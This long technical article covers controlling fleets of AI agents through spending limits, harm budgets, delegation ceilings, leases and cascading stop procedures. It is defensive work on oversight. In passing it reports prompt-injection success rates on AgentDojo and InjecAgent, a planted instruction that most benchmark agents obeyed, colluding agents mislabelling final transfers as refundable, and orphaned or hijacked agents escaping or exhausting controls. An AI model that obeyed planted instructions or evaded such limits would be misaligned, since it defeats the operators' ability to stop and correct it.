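When all the agents run in one process, the counter is in memory and checking it takes almost no time. Agents on several machines need a shared store, and Microsoft describes two ways to use it. In the strict method, the software reads the store before every call, which adds a network request. By default, TokenOps reads a local copy and updates the shared store just after each call. These copies are eventually consistent, meaning they agree only once the updates have spread.

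The overshoot then depends on how far the copies lag behind. If each of the seven agents makes one more call before its copy catches up, ordinary calls would exceed the budget by about 31 cents, while calls that ran to the 64,000-token limit could exceed it by about $10. An approximate counter is good enough when calls are small and the spending limit has some slack. The strict method with reservation is needed when calls are expensive or the company can't exceed the limit.

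If the shared store behind a strict counter goes down, the software has to either refuse all calls, which stops the fleet, or let them through without a limit. As a compromise, each machine could reserve a small amount from the store at a time, say $2, and count its own spending against it. The machine would then contact the store only when it needed more, and during an outage it could spend only what it had already reserved.

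### Limits on tokens, time, steps, depth and concurrency

Most agent software can limit other quantities besides money, and each limit catches a different problem.

| Limit | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Very long replies and contexts that keep growing. | Differences in price. At the prices above, an output token costs 100 times as much as a reread one. |
| Time | A run that hangs or drifts for hours. | A fast loop, like the one that cost $50,000 in under an hour. |
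| Steps | An agent that repeats itself without finishing. | A few very expensive steps, and the total for the tree if each agent counts separately. |
| Depth | Long chains of agents that start other agents. | One agent in a loop, or a parent with a great many children. |
| Concurrency | A sudden burst of parallel calls. | Slow spending that never ends. |

The number of agents running at once sets the *n* in the overshoot formula. At OpenClaw's maximum depth, the default limit of five children per agent allows 3,905 agents below the root, so the limit of eight running at once does much more to contain overspending. If each call costs up to $1.44, that limit would hold the overshoot to about $10 even without budget reservation.

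A step limit is harder to set well, since a legitimate task may take three steps or thirty. TokenOps therefore also checks for an agent that repeats an action and gets the same result. It first sends the agent a correction, then halts the run if the repetition continues. This might have caught the accounting agent early, if its attempts to fix the record were similar enough for the software to recognise them as repeats.

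AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends separate spending limits for each pass through an agent's loop, each task and each day. The per-pass limit catches a sudden runaway, and the daily limit catches many modest runs that add up. It also recommends a separate limit on tool calls, because tools may charge their own fees, and says to enforce all of these limits outside the agent's loop so that a prompt can't make the agent bypass them. These limits don't measure the damage an action could do. For example, a call that costs C1 four cents could send $40,000 to the wrong account.

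### What happens to unfinished work

A spending limit can stop a run at a bad moment. In Microsoft's demonstration, if the research agent has used most of the budget, TokenOps halts the run before the summarizer starts, so the company has paid for research but has no summary. Microsoft therefore treats a halt as a last resort. It has not yet published figures on how often TokenOps halts a run that should have continued.

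In the invoice run, a limit on model calls, like a block at the model gateway, doesn't stop payments that C1's model has already requested. But C1 can't make another model call to read the bank's replies and mark the invoices as paid, so a later run might treat them as unpaid and pay them again. The harness should therefore record each payment in ordinary code that needs no model call.

Slowing a run down, or throttling it, gives people more time to react. AWS recommends throttling for heavy but normal use, and a hard cutoff for a single session that is out of control. But throttling doesn't make the remaining work cheaper, so if C needs $5 to finish and has $3, it will still run out, only later.

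Steering saves money but can make the work worse. A cheaper model may sort mail well but match account numbers poorly. TokenOps and AWS also recommend shortening the context as it grows, which can lose an instruction. An operator could apply both measures to A and exempt C and C1.

The operator can also reserve part of the budget so that the run ends in an orderly way. With $1 in reserve, the agents would stop taking on new invoices once they had spent $19. The last dollar would pay for about 22 ordinary calls, enough to finish the current invoice, save their results and list what remains. Someone could then raise the limit and resume the run.

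## Can a budget limit harm as well as cost?

A cheap model call can send a large payment to the wrong account, so several papers from 2026 propose a second budget that each action draws on according to the harm it could cause. Software outside the agents checks this budget before the action's commit point, as it does with reservations of money.

### What separate approvals miss

Checking each action separately can catch a payment that is wrong in itself, but not harm that comes from many acceptable payments added together. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) gives the example of fifty procurement agents. Each buys for one product line and can place orders of up to $50,000. The company will tolerate $250,000 of exposure (possible loss) in a trading day. The agents normally buy at different times and stay within that limit. Then an alert about rising prices reaches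 all fifty, and each sensibly decides to buy immediately. Every order passes its own check, but together they push the company's exposure far above the limit.

Harm can also come from a combination of actions. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes cases in which one agent reads sensitive data and a later agent writes related values somewhere they shouldn't go, such as an external service. In the invoice run, A is allowed to read confidential mail and C1 is allowed to contact outsiders, but together they could leak what A has read. To catch this, the control has to account for what the agents have already done, as well as how much.

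### How the irreversibility budget works

Mohammadi's budget charges each effect for the loss likely to remain after every available remedy, such as a refund or a cancelled order. Since nobody knows that loss in advance, the charge is a cautious estimate:

*c*<sub>γ</sub>(*e*) = the loss that effect *e* will not exceed with probability γ

In Mohammadi's simulation, γ is 95%. The company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but in the worst 5% of cases it loses more than 52%. A $50,000 order therefore draws $26,000 from the budget, although the average loss would be $12,500.

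A trusted runtime, which is software that the agents can't alter, keeps a running balance for each principal. A principal can be an agent, the workflow it belongs to, or the company that owns them. When an agent proposes an order, the runtime does the following:

1. It identifies the type of effect from the tool and the request, not from the agent's description. If it can't identify the type, it uses the most expensive one that could apply.
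2. It looks up the charge.
3. It reserves the charge on the balances of the agent, the workflow and the company together, or denies the order if any of the three would exceed its budget.

The runtime can also escalate an order to someone who may approve a limited number of exceptions. Each approval creates a separate, recorded allocation rather than raising the budget, so the company can later distinguish the risks that someone accepted from those that went unnoticed.

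Suppose the company gives the invoice run a harm budget of $10,000, and C's list contains 40 payments of $4,000 each. Thirty-six go to familiar accounts. The company assumes it would lose 5% of such a payment in a bad case, so each one uses $200 of the budget. The other four go to a supplier that has just changed banks. Fraud is more likely there, so the company assumes a 60% loss, and each one uses $2,400.

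If C1 makes the familiar payments first, they use $7,200, and one payment to the new account brings the balance to $9,600. The runtime denies the other three payments until someone has checked the account. These percentages are invented, and a real company would need a source for its own.

### The procurement simulation

Mohammadi simulated the procurement fleet over 1,000 time steps. During 50 of those steps, a price alert made each agent 100 times as likely to propose an order. The local checks capped the size of each order and the rate at which each agent could buy. Mohammadi ran each version of the simulation 300 times.

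| Control | Agents | Average exposure, as a multiple of the $250,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Local checks only | 50 | 2.4 |
| Local checks only | 200 | 9.7 |
| Local checks only | 1,000 | 48 |
| Halt the fleet when losses reach the limit | 50 | 1.03 |
| The same, but losses show up 50 steps late | 50 | 2.2 |
| Shared budget | 10 to 1,000 | about 0.48 |

With fifty agents, the fleet exceeded the limit in all 300 runs under local checks and in none under the shared budget. Halting the fleet after the losses appeared was too late, because the orders had already gone out.

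The figure of 48 is less striking given that Mohammadi kept the limit at $250,000 as the fleet grew, while the average exposure per agent stayed at about $12,000. A company with a thousand buying agents would probably set a higher limit. The more general finding is that local checks let exposure grow in proportion to the number of agents.

The shared budget's perfect score also depends on the design of the simulation. Mohammadi set the charges using the same probability distribution that generated the losses, so the charges were correct by construction. They were also cautious. The runtime charged every order as though it would go badly, and most didn't, so exposure settled at about half the limit.

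Under the budget, all routine orders went through before the alert, but only 14% of orders went through during it. Once the budget was used up, even routine orders had to wait for the next period. Doubling the budget let more orders through, but 33% of runs then exceeded the limit.

Mohammadi also looked for evidence that real agents act alike in 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In one benchmark, agents with different tasks came across the same planted instruction, and on average 84% of them took the same external action. This supports the idea of a shared trigger, but the recordings can't show how much money a company would lose or recover.

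### Ceilings that shrink with delegation

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) sets six ceilings at the start of a session. They cover delegation depth, total "blast radius", the number of irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations of actions across domains, and computing cost. No agent can raise them, and an agent that would exceed one is suspended.

The blast radius is a score for the damage an agent could do through a resource, such as a database or an email system:

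blast = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the weights are defaults that a company can change. Sending an external email scores 0.78 in Muruaga's example. Two rules apply when a parent starts a child:

ceiling(child) ≤ ceiling(parent)

used(child) ≥ used(parent)

Under the second rule, a child inherits what its parent has already used, so delegation never gives an agent a fresh allowance. By default, a child's ceiling is 70% of its parent's. If R has a ceiling of 5, C gets 3.5 and C1 gets 2.45. If each payment scores 0.6 and no agent has used any of its allowance yet, C1 can make four payments before it has to stop. It could make all 40 only if R's ceiling were about 49.

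The score depends on the resource, not the amount, so a $40 payment and a $40,000 payment count the same. Muruaga's proof also covers only a single chain, such as R to C to C1. A, B and C could each have a ceiling of 3.5, for a total of more than twice R's ceiling. The company would still need a shared total like Mohammadi's to limit the siblings together.

Muruaga's design does more to prevent harmful combinations, because it also keeps a list of actions that are not allowed together in the same session. To test this, Muruaga inserted an attacker's tool call into agents' work on the AgentDojo benchmark. The defence cut the success rate of attempts to send data or money out from 75–100%, depending on the domain, to zero.

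However, the list has to be complete. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, removing one forbidden pair raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%. Even with the full list, 60.4% of attacks that needed only one permitted action succeeded. The defence also reduced task completion on AgentDojo by 8.6 to 13.9 percentage points, depending on whether a simulated person could approve blocked actions. There is less evidence for the ceilings themselves, only the proof and a set of constructed delegation scenarios.

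### A limit on expected violations

Some harms, such as a breach of confidentiality, are hard to price in dollars. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, which has the subtitle *Policies on Paths*, propose a limit on broken rules instead. Before each action, software estimates the probability π<sub>*j*</sub> that the action would break policy *j*, given what the agent and the rest of the fleet have done so far. It then combines the estimates:

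*v* = 1 − Π<sub>*j*</sub> (1 − π<sub>*j*</sub>)

If C1's last payment has a 2% chance of breaking an approval policy and a 3% chance of breaking a data policy, *v* is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 4.9%. The fleet limit *B* applies to *v*<sub>*T*</sub>, the score at the last step of each task, summed over all tasks:

E[Σ *v*<sub>*T*</sub>] ≤ *B*

The company tries to get as much useful work as possible within that limit. If *B* is 0.1, the expected number of tasks breaking a policy at any one time can be at most 0.1. Two invoice runs like this one would fit, but a third would not.

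In this basic form, a missing document counts as much as a stolen payroll, though Kaptein and colleagues say that a company can easily weight violations by their cost. A limit on the expected number of violations also ignores whether they happen together. A 10% chance of one violation and a 0.1% chance of a hundred at once both count as 0.1 expected violations, although the second could be a disaster. The scores aren't reliable probabilities yet. In the paper's reference implementation they indicate severity, because nobody has enough labelled records to check them against actual violations. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments.

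### Who sets the price, and what if it is wrong?

In Mohammadi's design, charges come from the tool's specification and a pricing service, so the budget's quality depends on the people who write and audit both. Even classifying tools roughly is difficult. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 agent tools into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. Their labels disagreed with the tools' built-in hints on 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. Sufi then rated 148 tools with help from an AI model. Only 75 of these ratings matched the original labels, and 67 put the tool in a class that is harder to undo. It isn't clear which ratings are right.

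An undo command doesn't guarantee that an agent's action will do little harm. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file to its state before an agent's edit, they also erased any work someone else had done on it since.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) prices an action against a safe default, such as drafting a large refund for approval instead of paying it. If the remaining reserve can't cover the difference, the runtime uses the default. The reserve needed to allow half of the agents' requested authority varied 22-fold across four test domains, so a company can't simply copy another's budget.

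It may be simpler to make actions easier to reverse. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that once an action needs compensation, no algorithm can avoid the cost, but better tools can reduce it. For example, C1 could schedule its payments for the next morning, giving the company time to withdraw a wrong one.

Mohammadi tested what happens when the charges are wrong:

| Error | Runs that exceeded the limit |
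|---|---|
| Charges at half their correct level | 32% |
| Colluding agents pass off final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| The shared trigger also cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same, but the runtime corrects the charges after five time steps | 39% |

Charges can also be too high. At four times the correct level, only 5% of the proposed value went through. But an operator can see that work has stopped, whereas they get no warning that charges are too low until losses occur. It's therefore safer to start with high charges and lower them as evidence comes in.

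A 95% charge can also miss rare but large losses. Suppose a payment has a 4% chance of going entirely to a fraudster and otherwise loses nothing. The loss at the 95% level is zero, so the runtime would charge nothing, however many such payments C1 made. Mohammadi mentions an alternative, expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. It would charge 80% of the payment.

Failures with a shared cause are harder to price. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) shows that adding agents doesn't spread out this risk. Suppose a fault in the model that all the agents use has a 1% chance of occurring and would cost $10,000 per agent. The expected loss is $100 per agent, but the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is $2,000 per agent, whether the company runs ten agents or a thousand. Using several models would help, though agents that respond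 to one another could still fail together. Nagaraj and Lee are Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity. Their numbers are also illustrative, so the paper provides the mathematics but doesn't estimate the actual risk.

### Which agents stop when the budget runs out?

Mohammadi's basic rule denies any effect that would take the balance over the limit, so the order of arrival determines which effects go through. In the invoice example, suppose C1 first submits the four payments to the new account, which are the riskiest. They use $9,600, two familiar payments use the rest, and the runtime denies the other 34, which are among the safest. C1 makes six payments in this order, but would make 37 from the same list at the same prices if it submitted the familiar ones first.

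Kaptein and colleagues leave the choice to each company's policy and mention three criteria: the value of the task, the agent's risk class and the order of arrival. Order of arrival needs no judgment, but it favours fast agents, and a hijacked agent could use up the budget to block the others. Ranking tasks by value protects important work if someone has agreed the ranking in advance. Stopping the riskiest agents first would suit the invoice run, where the payments to the new account should wait anyway. This would suit a security team less well, because its riskiest agent might be the one trying to contain an attack.

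Separate allowances make the choice less drastic. In Mohammadi's simulation, a rogue workflow that shared a budget with an innocent one cut the innocent one's output to 48%. A sub-budget of 60% of the total raised it to 89%. In another test, allowing up to 50 approved exceptions per period restored 93% of the work after the price alert, but added $75,000 in recorded exposure. For the invoice run, the company could reserve $7,200 for familiar accounts so that payments to new ones couldn't use it up.

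An agent can keep retrying after a denial, and Chen found that models differed in how many more actions they proposed. Muruaga's design prevents these retries by suspending the agent immediately.

Stopping C1 would release the reservations for payments it hadn't sent, but the charges for completed payments would remain. If a completed payment had gone to the wrong account, the company would still need to recall it, so the runtime should allow recalls and refunds even when the budget is used up.

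## How does a stop reach every agent below the one that was stopped?

Stopping agent C does not by itself stop its sub-agent C1. To stop both, software can pass the order down the tree, or it can make C1's permission to run expire soon after C's. A thorough cascade stop uses both methods, because an order can fail to reach an agent and permission takes time to expire.

### What existing products do

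According to OpenClaw's spring 2026 documentation, typing `/stop` in the main chat aborts the main agent's run and the active sub-agents below it, including nested ones. The command `/subagents kill` with an identifier stops one sub-agent and its children, while `/subagents kill all` stops every sub-agent but leaves the main agent running. The current command page no longer lists `kill`, so operators should check whether newer releases can still stop a single subtree.

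OpenClaw's limits on depth and children per agent determine how many agents a stop may have to reach. The defaults allow only five below the main agent, but the maximum settings of five levels and twenty children per agent allow about 3.4 million. Only eight can run at once, and the rest wait in a queue. A stop must also empty the queue, or waiting agents will start as the running ones end. OpenClaw promises to stop "active" runs, and a careful operator would test whether that includes the waiting ones.

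In Amazon's L3M runtime, retiring an agent retires its whole subtree, deepest agent first. According to Eisenach and colleagues, the runtime deletes each agent's working directory and the record of its permissions, so nothing can run as that agent again. Its log and finished work remain for inspection. Each agent's name starts with its parent's name, so C's child C1 would be `R/C/C1`, and one search for names that begin with `R/C` returns C and everything below it. L3M's main proofs cover permissions, budgets and undoing edits, but not how quickly a subtree stops.

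A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, cancels one task at a time and has no mechanism for extending a cancellation to the tasks below it. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the server tries to cancel the task but doesn't guarantee success, and the request has no defined field for tasks that the receiving agent has passed on to others. An operator who lists the tasks to cancel each one may not see them all, because a server returns only those the operator's credentials allow.

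In other software, the cascade depends on how the parent started the child. Trigger.dev, a service for running background jobs, used to cancel only the parent. Allam, the company's chief technology officer, announced in *Task cancellation propagation* that a cancel would now reach every child task whose parent is waiting for its result, and the children of those tasks. The cancel still doesn't reach "fire and forget" tasks, which a parent starts without waiting. If C had started C1 that way, C1 would keep paying. Allam also warns that the cascade is best effort and may come too late for tasks that are about to finish.

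Temporal, the durable-execution engine that Khan tested, lets developers choose what happens to child workflows when their parent closes for any reason. By default, Temporal terminates them. A developer can instead have it request cancellation, which gives a child time to clean up, or abandon the child, which lets it continue. Abandoning a child is sometimes right. For example, if C had started an agent to recall a wrong payment, the company would want that agent to keep running after C stopped.

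The underlying idea comes from structured concurrency, which Nathaniel J. Smith popularised in a 2018 essay on parallel programming. Smith's rule is that a block of code that starts parallel tasks cannot end until all of them have ended, so no task is left running as an orphan. L3M offers a version of this rule for agents. It has two spawning rights, and a parent with the more limited one can start only children that the runtime retires when the call that started them returns. Under Smith's rule, however, a child that hangs also keeps its parent from finishing.

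Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticises UC Berkeley's guidelines for treating shutdown as though it ended a single entity. By the time someone stops an agent, it may have delegated tasks and handed out keys, and "killing the parent does not recall the children". That is true of A2A and the old Trigger.dev, but OpenClaw and L3M show that a runtime can recall the children if it keeps track of them. The article recommends several layers of control, including quarantine, limits on messages between agents, and caps on spending and scope. It promotes its author's own catalogue of 48 controls, reports no tests of them, and does not explain how a kill switch would find the children.

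### A full stop, step by step

None of these products documents a complete procedure, but their parts and some older designs suggest one. Suppose the operator orders a stop of C's subtree:

1. Forbid new agents. The control plane marks C as stopping and saves the mark to disk. From then on it refuses to start any agent whose chain of ancestors includes C.
2. Fence effects. The tool gateways refuse payments, emails and other effects from the subtree, apart from a short list of clean-up actions such as withdrawing a scheduled transfer.
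3. List the descendants, including those that are waiting in a queue, asleep or running on another system.
4. Signal each of them to stop and save its work.
5. Wait for a set time, say 30 seconds.
6. Kill whatever is still running.
7. Revoke the subtree's credentials.
8. Confirm that nothing is left, and name any agent whose state is unknown.

The fence prevents the most harm. Once it is up, C1 can't submit another payment through the gateway, even if the remaining steps take several minutes. A tool call that passed the gateway earlier may still take effect. The later steps save work, stop spending on model calls and catch agents that have found a way around the gateway.

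Steps 4 to 6 follow a decades-old pattern. In Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone switches, processes called supervisors start, watch and stop other processes. A supervisor asks a worker process to shut down, waits five seconds by default, and then kills it. Kubernetes, which runs programs across clusters of machines, waits 30 seconds by default. An agent in the middle of a slow model call may need longer than either. With the fence up, a longer wait adds little beyond a few more calls.

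The operator revokes credentials late in the stop because the control plane may need them to cancel work elsewhere. In some configurations of the A2A server described in Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, a caller can cancel a task only with permission to run agents. If the operator revoked C's login first, a cancel request sent under that login would fail. But if an attacker has stolen the login, the operator should revoke it immediately and cancel C's remote tasks with an administrator's credentials.

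### Why admission has to close before the list is made

The order of steps 1 and 3 matters because agents can start new agents while the stop is in progress. Suppose the operator stops B while B2 is about to start B2a to check some credit notes.

| Time | If the control plane lists first | If it closes admission first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | It lists B, B1 and B2. | It marks B as stopping. |
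| 1 second | B2 starts B2a. | B2 asks to start B2a. The control plane finds the mark on B and refuses. |
| 2 seconds | It signals B, B1 and B2. | It lists B, B1 and B2, then signals them. |
| 40 seconds | B, B1 and B2 have ended. B2a is still running and is on no list. | B, B1 and B2 have ended, and nothing else is running. |

The control plane could list the agents again and find B2a. By then B2a might have started another agent, so repeated listing works only if the control plane finds and stops agents faster than they start new ones.

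Closing admission removes the race. If the control plane handles B2's request to start B2a before marking B, B2a is already in the register when the control plane makes its list. If it handles the request after marking B, the request fails. This only works if checking for the mark and registering the new agent are a single step, just as checking and reserving a budget must be. Otherwise, the control plane could check B2's request and find no mark, then mark B and make its list, and only then add B2a to the register.

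The argument covers only agents that start through the control plane. If B2 can run shell commands, it might directly launch another copy of the agent software that the register would never include. Linux closes this gap on a single machine with control groups, named sets of processes. A new process automatically joins its parent's group. Since 2021, an administrator has been able to write "1" to a file called `cgroup.kill` to kill every process in a group and in all the groups below it, including any that are just starting. Another file, `pids.max`, limits how many processes a group may contain. Setting it to zero is the operating system's version of step 1, since it prevents new processes while the existing ones save their work.

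A company could give each agent a control group inside its parent's. B2a would then be in B2's group no matter how B2 started it. But a control group covers only processes on one machine, so it can't stop an agent that runs on another machine or currently has no process.

### Parents first or leaves first?

With admission closed and the fence up, the control plane can end C before C1 or C1 before C.

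Stopping parents first prevents them from assigning more work. C can no longer give C1 a revised payment list or react when C1 stops. But if the control plane crashes after stopping C and before stopping C1, C1 becomes an orphan. When a sub-agent finishes and its parent has gone, OpenClaw also tries to deliver the sub-agent's report to the parent's own parent. R might therefore receive C1's list of completed payments and act on it, although the operator had stopped the whole payment branch.

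Ending leaves first avoids orphans even if the stop is interrupted, because every running agent still has its parent. C can also save whatever C1 last reported. But C may treat C1's end as an ordinary failure and start a replacement, or submit the payments itself. The mark on C prevents the replacement and the fence prevents the payments, so ending leaves first is safe only after steps 1 and 2.

L3M and Erlang's supervisors stop the children before the parent. Kubernetes supports either order. In "background" deletion, it removes the owner object immediately and then cleans up its dependents. In "foreground" deletion, it marks the owner for deletion but keeps it until it has removed the dependents that are set to block the owner's deletion. Its "orphan" setting leaves the dependents alone.

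The main drawback of going level by level is the time it takes. R's tree has three levels, so if the control plane waited 30 seconds at each, a full stop could take 90 seconds. It is quicker to signal every agent at once, wait 30 seconds, and then kill any that are still running, from the deepest level up. The kills take almost no time, so their order adds no delay.

### How long an orphan can survive

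A stop order can fail to arrive, for example because the network is down or the machine that should send it has crashed. Reid and colleagues warn that sub-agents can then "continue running invisibly and ungoverned" after their supervisor has ended, and they recommend three controls.

The first is recursive shutdown, in which an agent that starts others also passes a shutdown signal on to them. Reid and colleagues want this to be a core capability of such an agent. It works when C shuts down in an orderly way, but if an operator kills C's process, C can no longer send the signal, so the control plane sends the signals itself in the procedure above. The other two controls are for cases in which the signal has failed. One is a time limit on each agent's life, and the other is a set of ceilings on the number of sub-agents, their rate of calls and their use of resources. The study does not commit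 the Australian government to anything, and it recommends the three controls without measuring how well they work.

Many products leave the time limit to the user. According to OpenClaw's documentation from the spring, a sub-agent has no time limit by default, so an orphan could run until it finished its task or someone noticed it. An example configuration sets the limit at 900 seconds. If C1 submits a payment every 20 seconds, an orphaned C1 could still make up to 45 payments before reaching that limit. A shorter limit would reduce the damage but would end legitimate jobs that need longer.

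A lease avoids this conflict. Like the renewable permissions in Tallam's design, it expires after a short time *L* unless renewed. A healthy agent can therefore run all day, while an orphaned one soon stops, after a delay that depends on who renews the lease.

Suppose each parent renews its children's leases, each for a full *L*, and R crashes at time 0. C's last renewal came no later than time 0, so C's lease expires by *L*. Until then C is still running and can renew C1's lease. If it does so just before *L*, C1 can continue until almost 2*L*. Each further level adds another *L*. An agent *d* levels below the root can therefore outlive it by up to

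*d* × *L*

With a 60-second lease, C1, which is two levels below R, could keep running for 120 seconds after R crashed and submit up to six payments.

The delay no longer grows with depth if no lease may outlast the parent's own. Each renewal at time *t* then sets

expiry(child) = min(*t* + *L*, expiry(parent))

R needs a lease too, which the control plane renews. When R crashes, that lease has at most *L* left. C's lease expires no later than R's, and C1's no later than C's, so every agent in the tree stops within

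*L*

C1 now has at most 60 seconds and three payments. At OpenClaw's maximum depth of five levels, the same change cuts the worst case from five minutes to one. Tallam's rule that a child's permission may not outlast its parent's has this effect if the software compares expiry times. If it compared only lease lengths, it would accept a 60-second lease under another 60-second lease, and the longer delay would return.

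The cap makes frequent renewals necessary. Suppose every agent's lease comes up for renewal once every *h* seconds, at unrelated moments. Just before R's renewal, R has *L* − *h* left. If C renews at that moment it receives the same, and by its next renewal it is down to *L* − 2*h*. C1 can fall to *L* − 3*h*. To keep a healthy agent *d* levels down from losing its lease,

*h* < *L* / (*d* + 1)

For C1 that means renewing more often than every 20 seconds. For Anthropic's 30,000 agents, renewals at that interval would come to 1,500 a second, which an ordinary database could probably handle. The control plane could instead renew each agent's lease itself, after checking that all the agent's ancestors are still running. That removes the chain of renewals, but every agent then needs a connection to the control plane.

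Something outside the agent has to enforce the expiry. C1's harness could check the lease before each step, but it might fail to do so if it hangs or has a bug. The model gateway and the payment gateway can refuse requests from an agent whose lease has run out.

Leases also mean that a control plane outage can stop the whole fleet. If the outage prevents renewal of R's lease for more than a minute, healthy agents stop along with the orphans. A longer lease lets the fleet keep running through a longer outage, but it gives every orphan the same extra time. The right length depends on whether stopping healthy agents or letting orphans run longer would cost the company more.

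A population cap also limits the damage, by limiting how many orphans there can be. Eight orphans that each paid an invoice every 20 seconds could make 360 payments under a 900-second time limit, and 24 under a capped 60-second lease. But the cap has to count orphans. After a while, OpenClaw assumes that a run without a recorded end is no longer alive, and leaves it out of both the list of active sub-agents and the count it checks against each session's limit. This prevents a crashed agent from taking up a place forever, but an old orphan that was still working would also disappear from the list and the count.

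### Agents that start again

Some software restarts agents automatically, which can undo a stop. An Erlang supervisor restarts a "permanent" process whenever it ends, even if somebody killed it. To end the process for good, an administrator has to tell the supervisor to stop it. Kubernetes also replaces what it loses. If a program should have three copies and someone deletes one, Kubernetes starts another, so the administrator has to lower the required number or delete the object that sets it.

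OpenClaw's restart recovery raises the same problem. All its ordinary sub-agents share one process, the gateway. After the gateway restarts:

1. OpenClaw discards old unfinished runs, except for sub-agents that it has marked as aborted by the restart.
2. It sends each marked sub-agent a message telling it to resume, and then clears the mark.
3. If the same sub-agent needs recovery repeatedly within a short time, OpenClaw puts a "tombstone" on its session and stops resuming it automatically.

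Resuming sub-agents after a crash is useful because long research tasks can continue. But an operator who restarts the gateway to get rid of a misbehaving sub-agent might see it resume moments later. OpenClaw describes the tombstone as a guard against repeated failures. An operator's stop order needs a similar record, so the control plane in step 1 saves its mark to disk. Any recovery process should check for that mark on the agent and all its ancestors before resuming anything.

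A report from a surviving sub-agent could also restart its stopped parent. OpenClaw delivers such a report by steering the parent's current run or, if necessary, starting a new turn in the parent's session. If a stop aborted R but missed A, A's report on the supplier mail might restart R. The control plane should therefore discard reports from a stopped subtree or hold them for a person to read.

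Agents can also schedule work for later. Suppose C creates a job that starts an agent at nine the next morning to retry failed payments. Until then, the job has no process for an operator to kill and doesn't appear on any list of running agents. The simplest precaution is to prevent agents from creating such jobs. OpenClaw's example configuration, for instance, denies sub-agents its scheduling tool, `cron`. If agents do need to schedule work, each job should carry the identifier of the agent that created it, and the scheduler should check for a stop mark when the job comes due. C's job would then fail the next morning, while the company's own monthly schedule for starting R would still work.

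Agents in Eisenach and colleagues' L3M system spend most of their time asleep. An agent with nothing to do has no running process, and a background program wakes it when a timer fires or a message arrives. Killing every L3M process on a machine would therefore stop the fleet only until the next message. Retirement works on sleeping agents because it deletes the permissions they would need to run, along with any timers their parents had set for them.

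### Agents on other firms' systems

C might hand the transfers to an agent that belongs to the bank, and that agent might start its own sub-agents. The company's control plane can't mark, list or kill any of them. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may run every agent, several may work under agreed rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure where no central party has the authority to enforce a shutdown. The company can carry out the full procedure only in the first setting, and in the other two it has to ask others to do part of it.

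Vendors' documentation shows that an agent can keep working after a request to cancel. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* describes A2A cancellation as cooperative. Google Cloud's *Method* entry for the same operation says a caller should expect no more updates about the task "if supported". A cancelled task and one that has only stopped reporting look the same from outside, so silence doesn't prove that the work has ended. Agent Client Protocol's *request cancellation*, which covers the protocol that links code editors to coding agents, makes passing a cancellation on optional. Supporting cancellation is also optional, because some programs can do only one thing at a time and would not read the request until they had finished.

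The difficulty can arise inside a single company when its agents run as separate services. In *How to propagate cancellation across multi-level LangGraph agents*, a developer asks how a user's click on "cancel" can reach the deepest active agent when a supervisor, a sub-agent and a sub-sub-agent communicate over A2A and each service runs in several copies. Under A2A, each service would have to keep a record of the tasks it had passed on and cancel them in turn. The request also has to reach the copy that is doing the work, so the copies need a shared register.

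BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a proposal from a banking standards group, says that under A2A an operator has to track down every worker agent separately. It would give each worker a token derived from its parent's, so that revoking the parent's token would immediately revoke all those below it. BIAN is promoting its own remedy, but the A2A specification supports its criticism. As with any credential, how quickly the revocation took effect would depend on how often the other firm's tools checked the token.

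A company can partly protect itself by limiting what it hands over. It could give the bank's agent one batch of payments at a time, with a token that expires after a few minutes, and send the next batch only after receiving a report on the last. A stop would then leave at most one batch outside the company's control. The company could also ask for a contract that requires the bank to pass cancellations on to its sub-agents and report the final state of each payment.

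### Knowing when the whole tree has stopped

In a plain tree, confirmation of a stop can travel upwards. C1 reports that it has ended, and C reports only after hearing from C1 and ending its own work. This fails when agents give work to agents in other branches. If C1 asks B2 to mark an invoice as paid, B2 may still be acting on that request after C1 and C have both reported.

Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten solved a general form of this problem in 1980. They considered a computation that begins at one node and spreads as nodes send one another work, and asked how the first node can tell that all of it has ended. Applied to agents, their method has four rules:

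1. An agent acknowledges every piece of work it receives exactly once.
2. An agent that is free when work arrives remembers who sent it and holds that acknowledgement back.
3. An agent that is already holding one back acknowledges any further work immediately.
4. An agent sends the acknowledgement it has held back once it has nothing left to do and has received acknowledgements for all the work it sent to others.

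When R has nothing left to do and is owed no acknowledgements, no agent is working and no work is in transit. In the example, B2 is already holding back an acknowledgement to B when C1's request arrives, so it acknowledges C1 immediately. C1 and C can then finish, but B2 can't acknowledge B until it has dealt with the invoice, so R keeps waiting. The method therefore shows when the whole run has ended, but not whether all the work that began with C has finished, because B2 may still be working on C1's request after C has acknowledged R.

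It also assumes that no message gets lost and no agent crashes. A killed agent never sends its acknowledgement, so R would wait forever. That is safer than announcing too early that everything has stopped, but it doesn't help an operator who has just killed half the tree. The control plane has to acknowledge on a killed agent's behalf and keep track of any work that agent had given to others. To do that, it needs evidence from outside the agent that the agent has ended. On a single machine, Linux provides this in a control group's `cgroup.events` file, where `populated` changes from 1 to 0 when no processes are left running in the group or any group below it.

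There may be no such evidence for an agent on the bank's system. If the bank's agent never replies, the control plane should report the status of its task as unknown, and the company should ask the bank about the payments before anyone sends them again.

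## What if other agents have already used the stopped agent's output?

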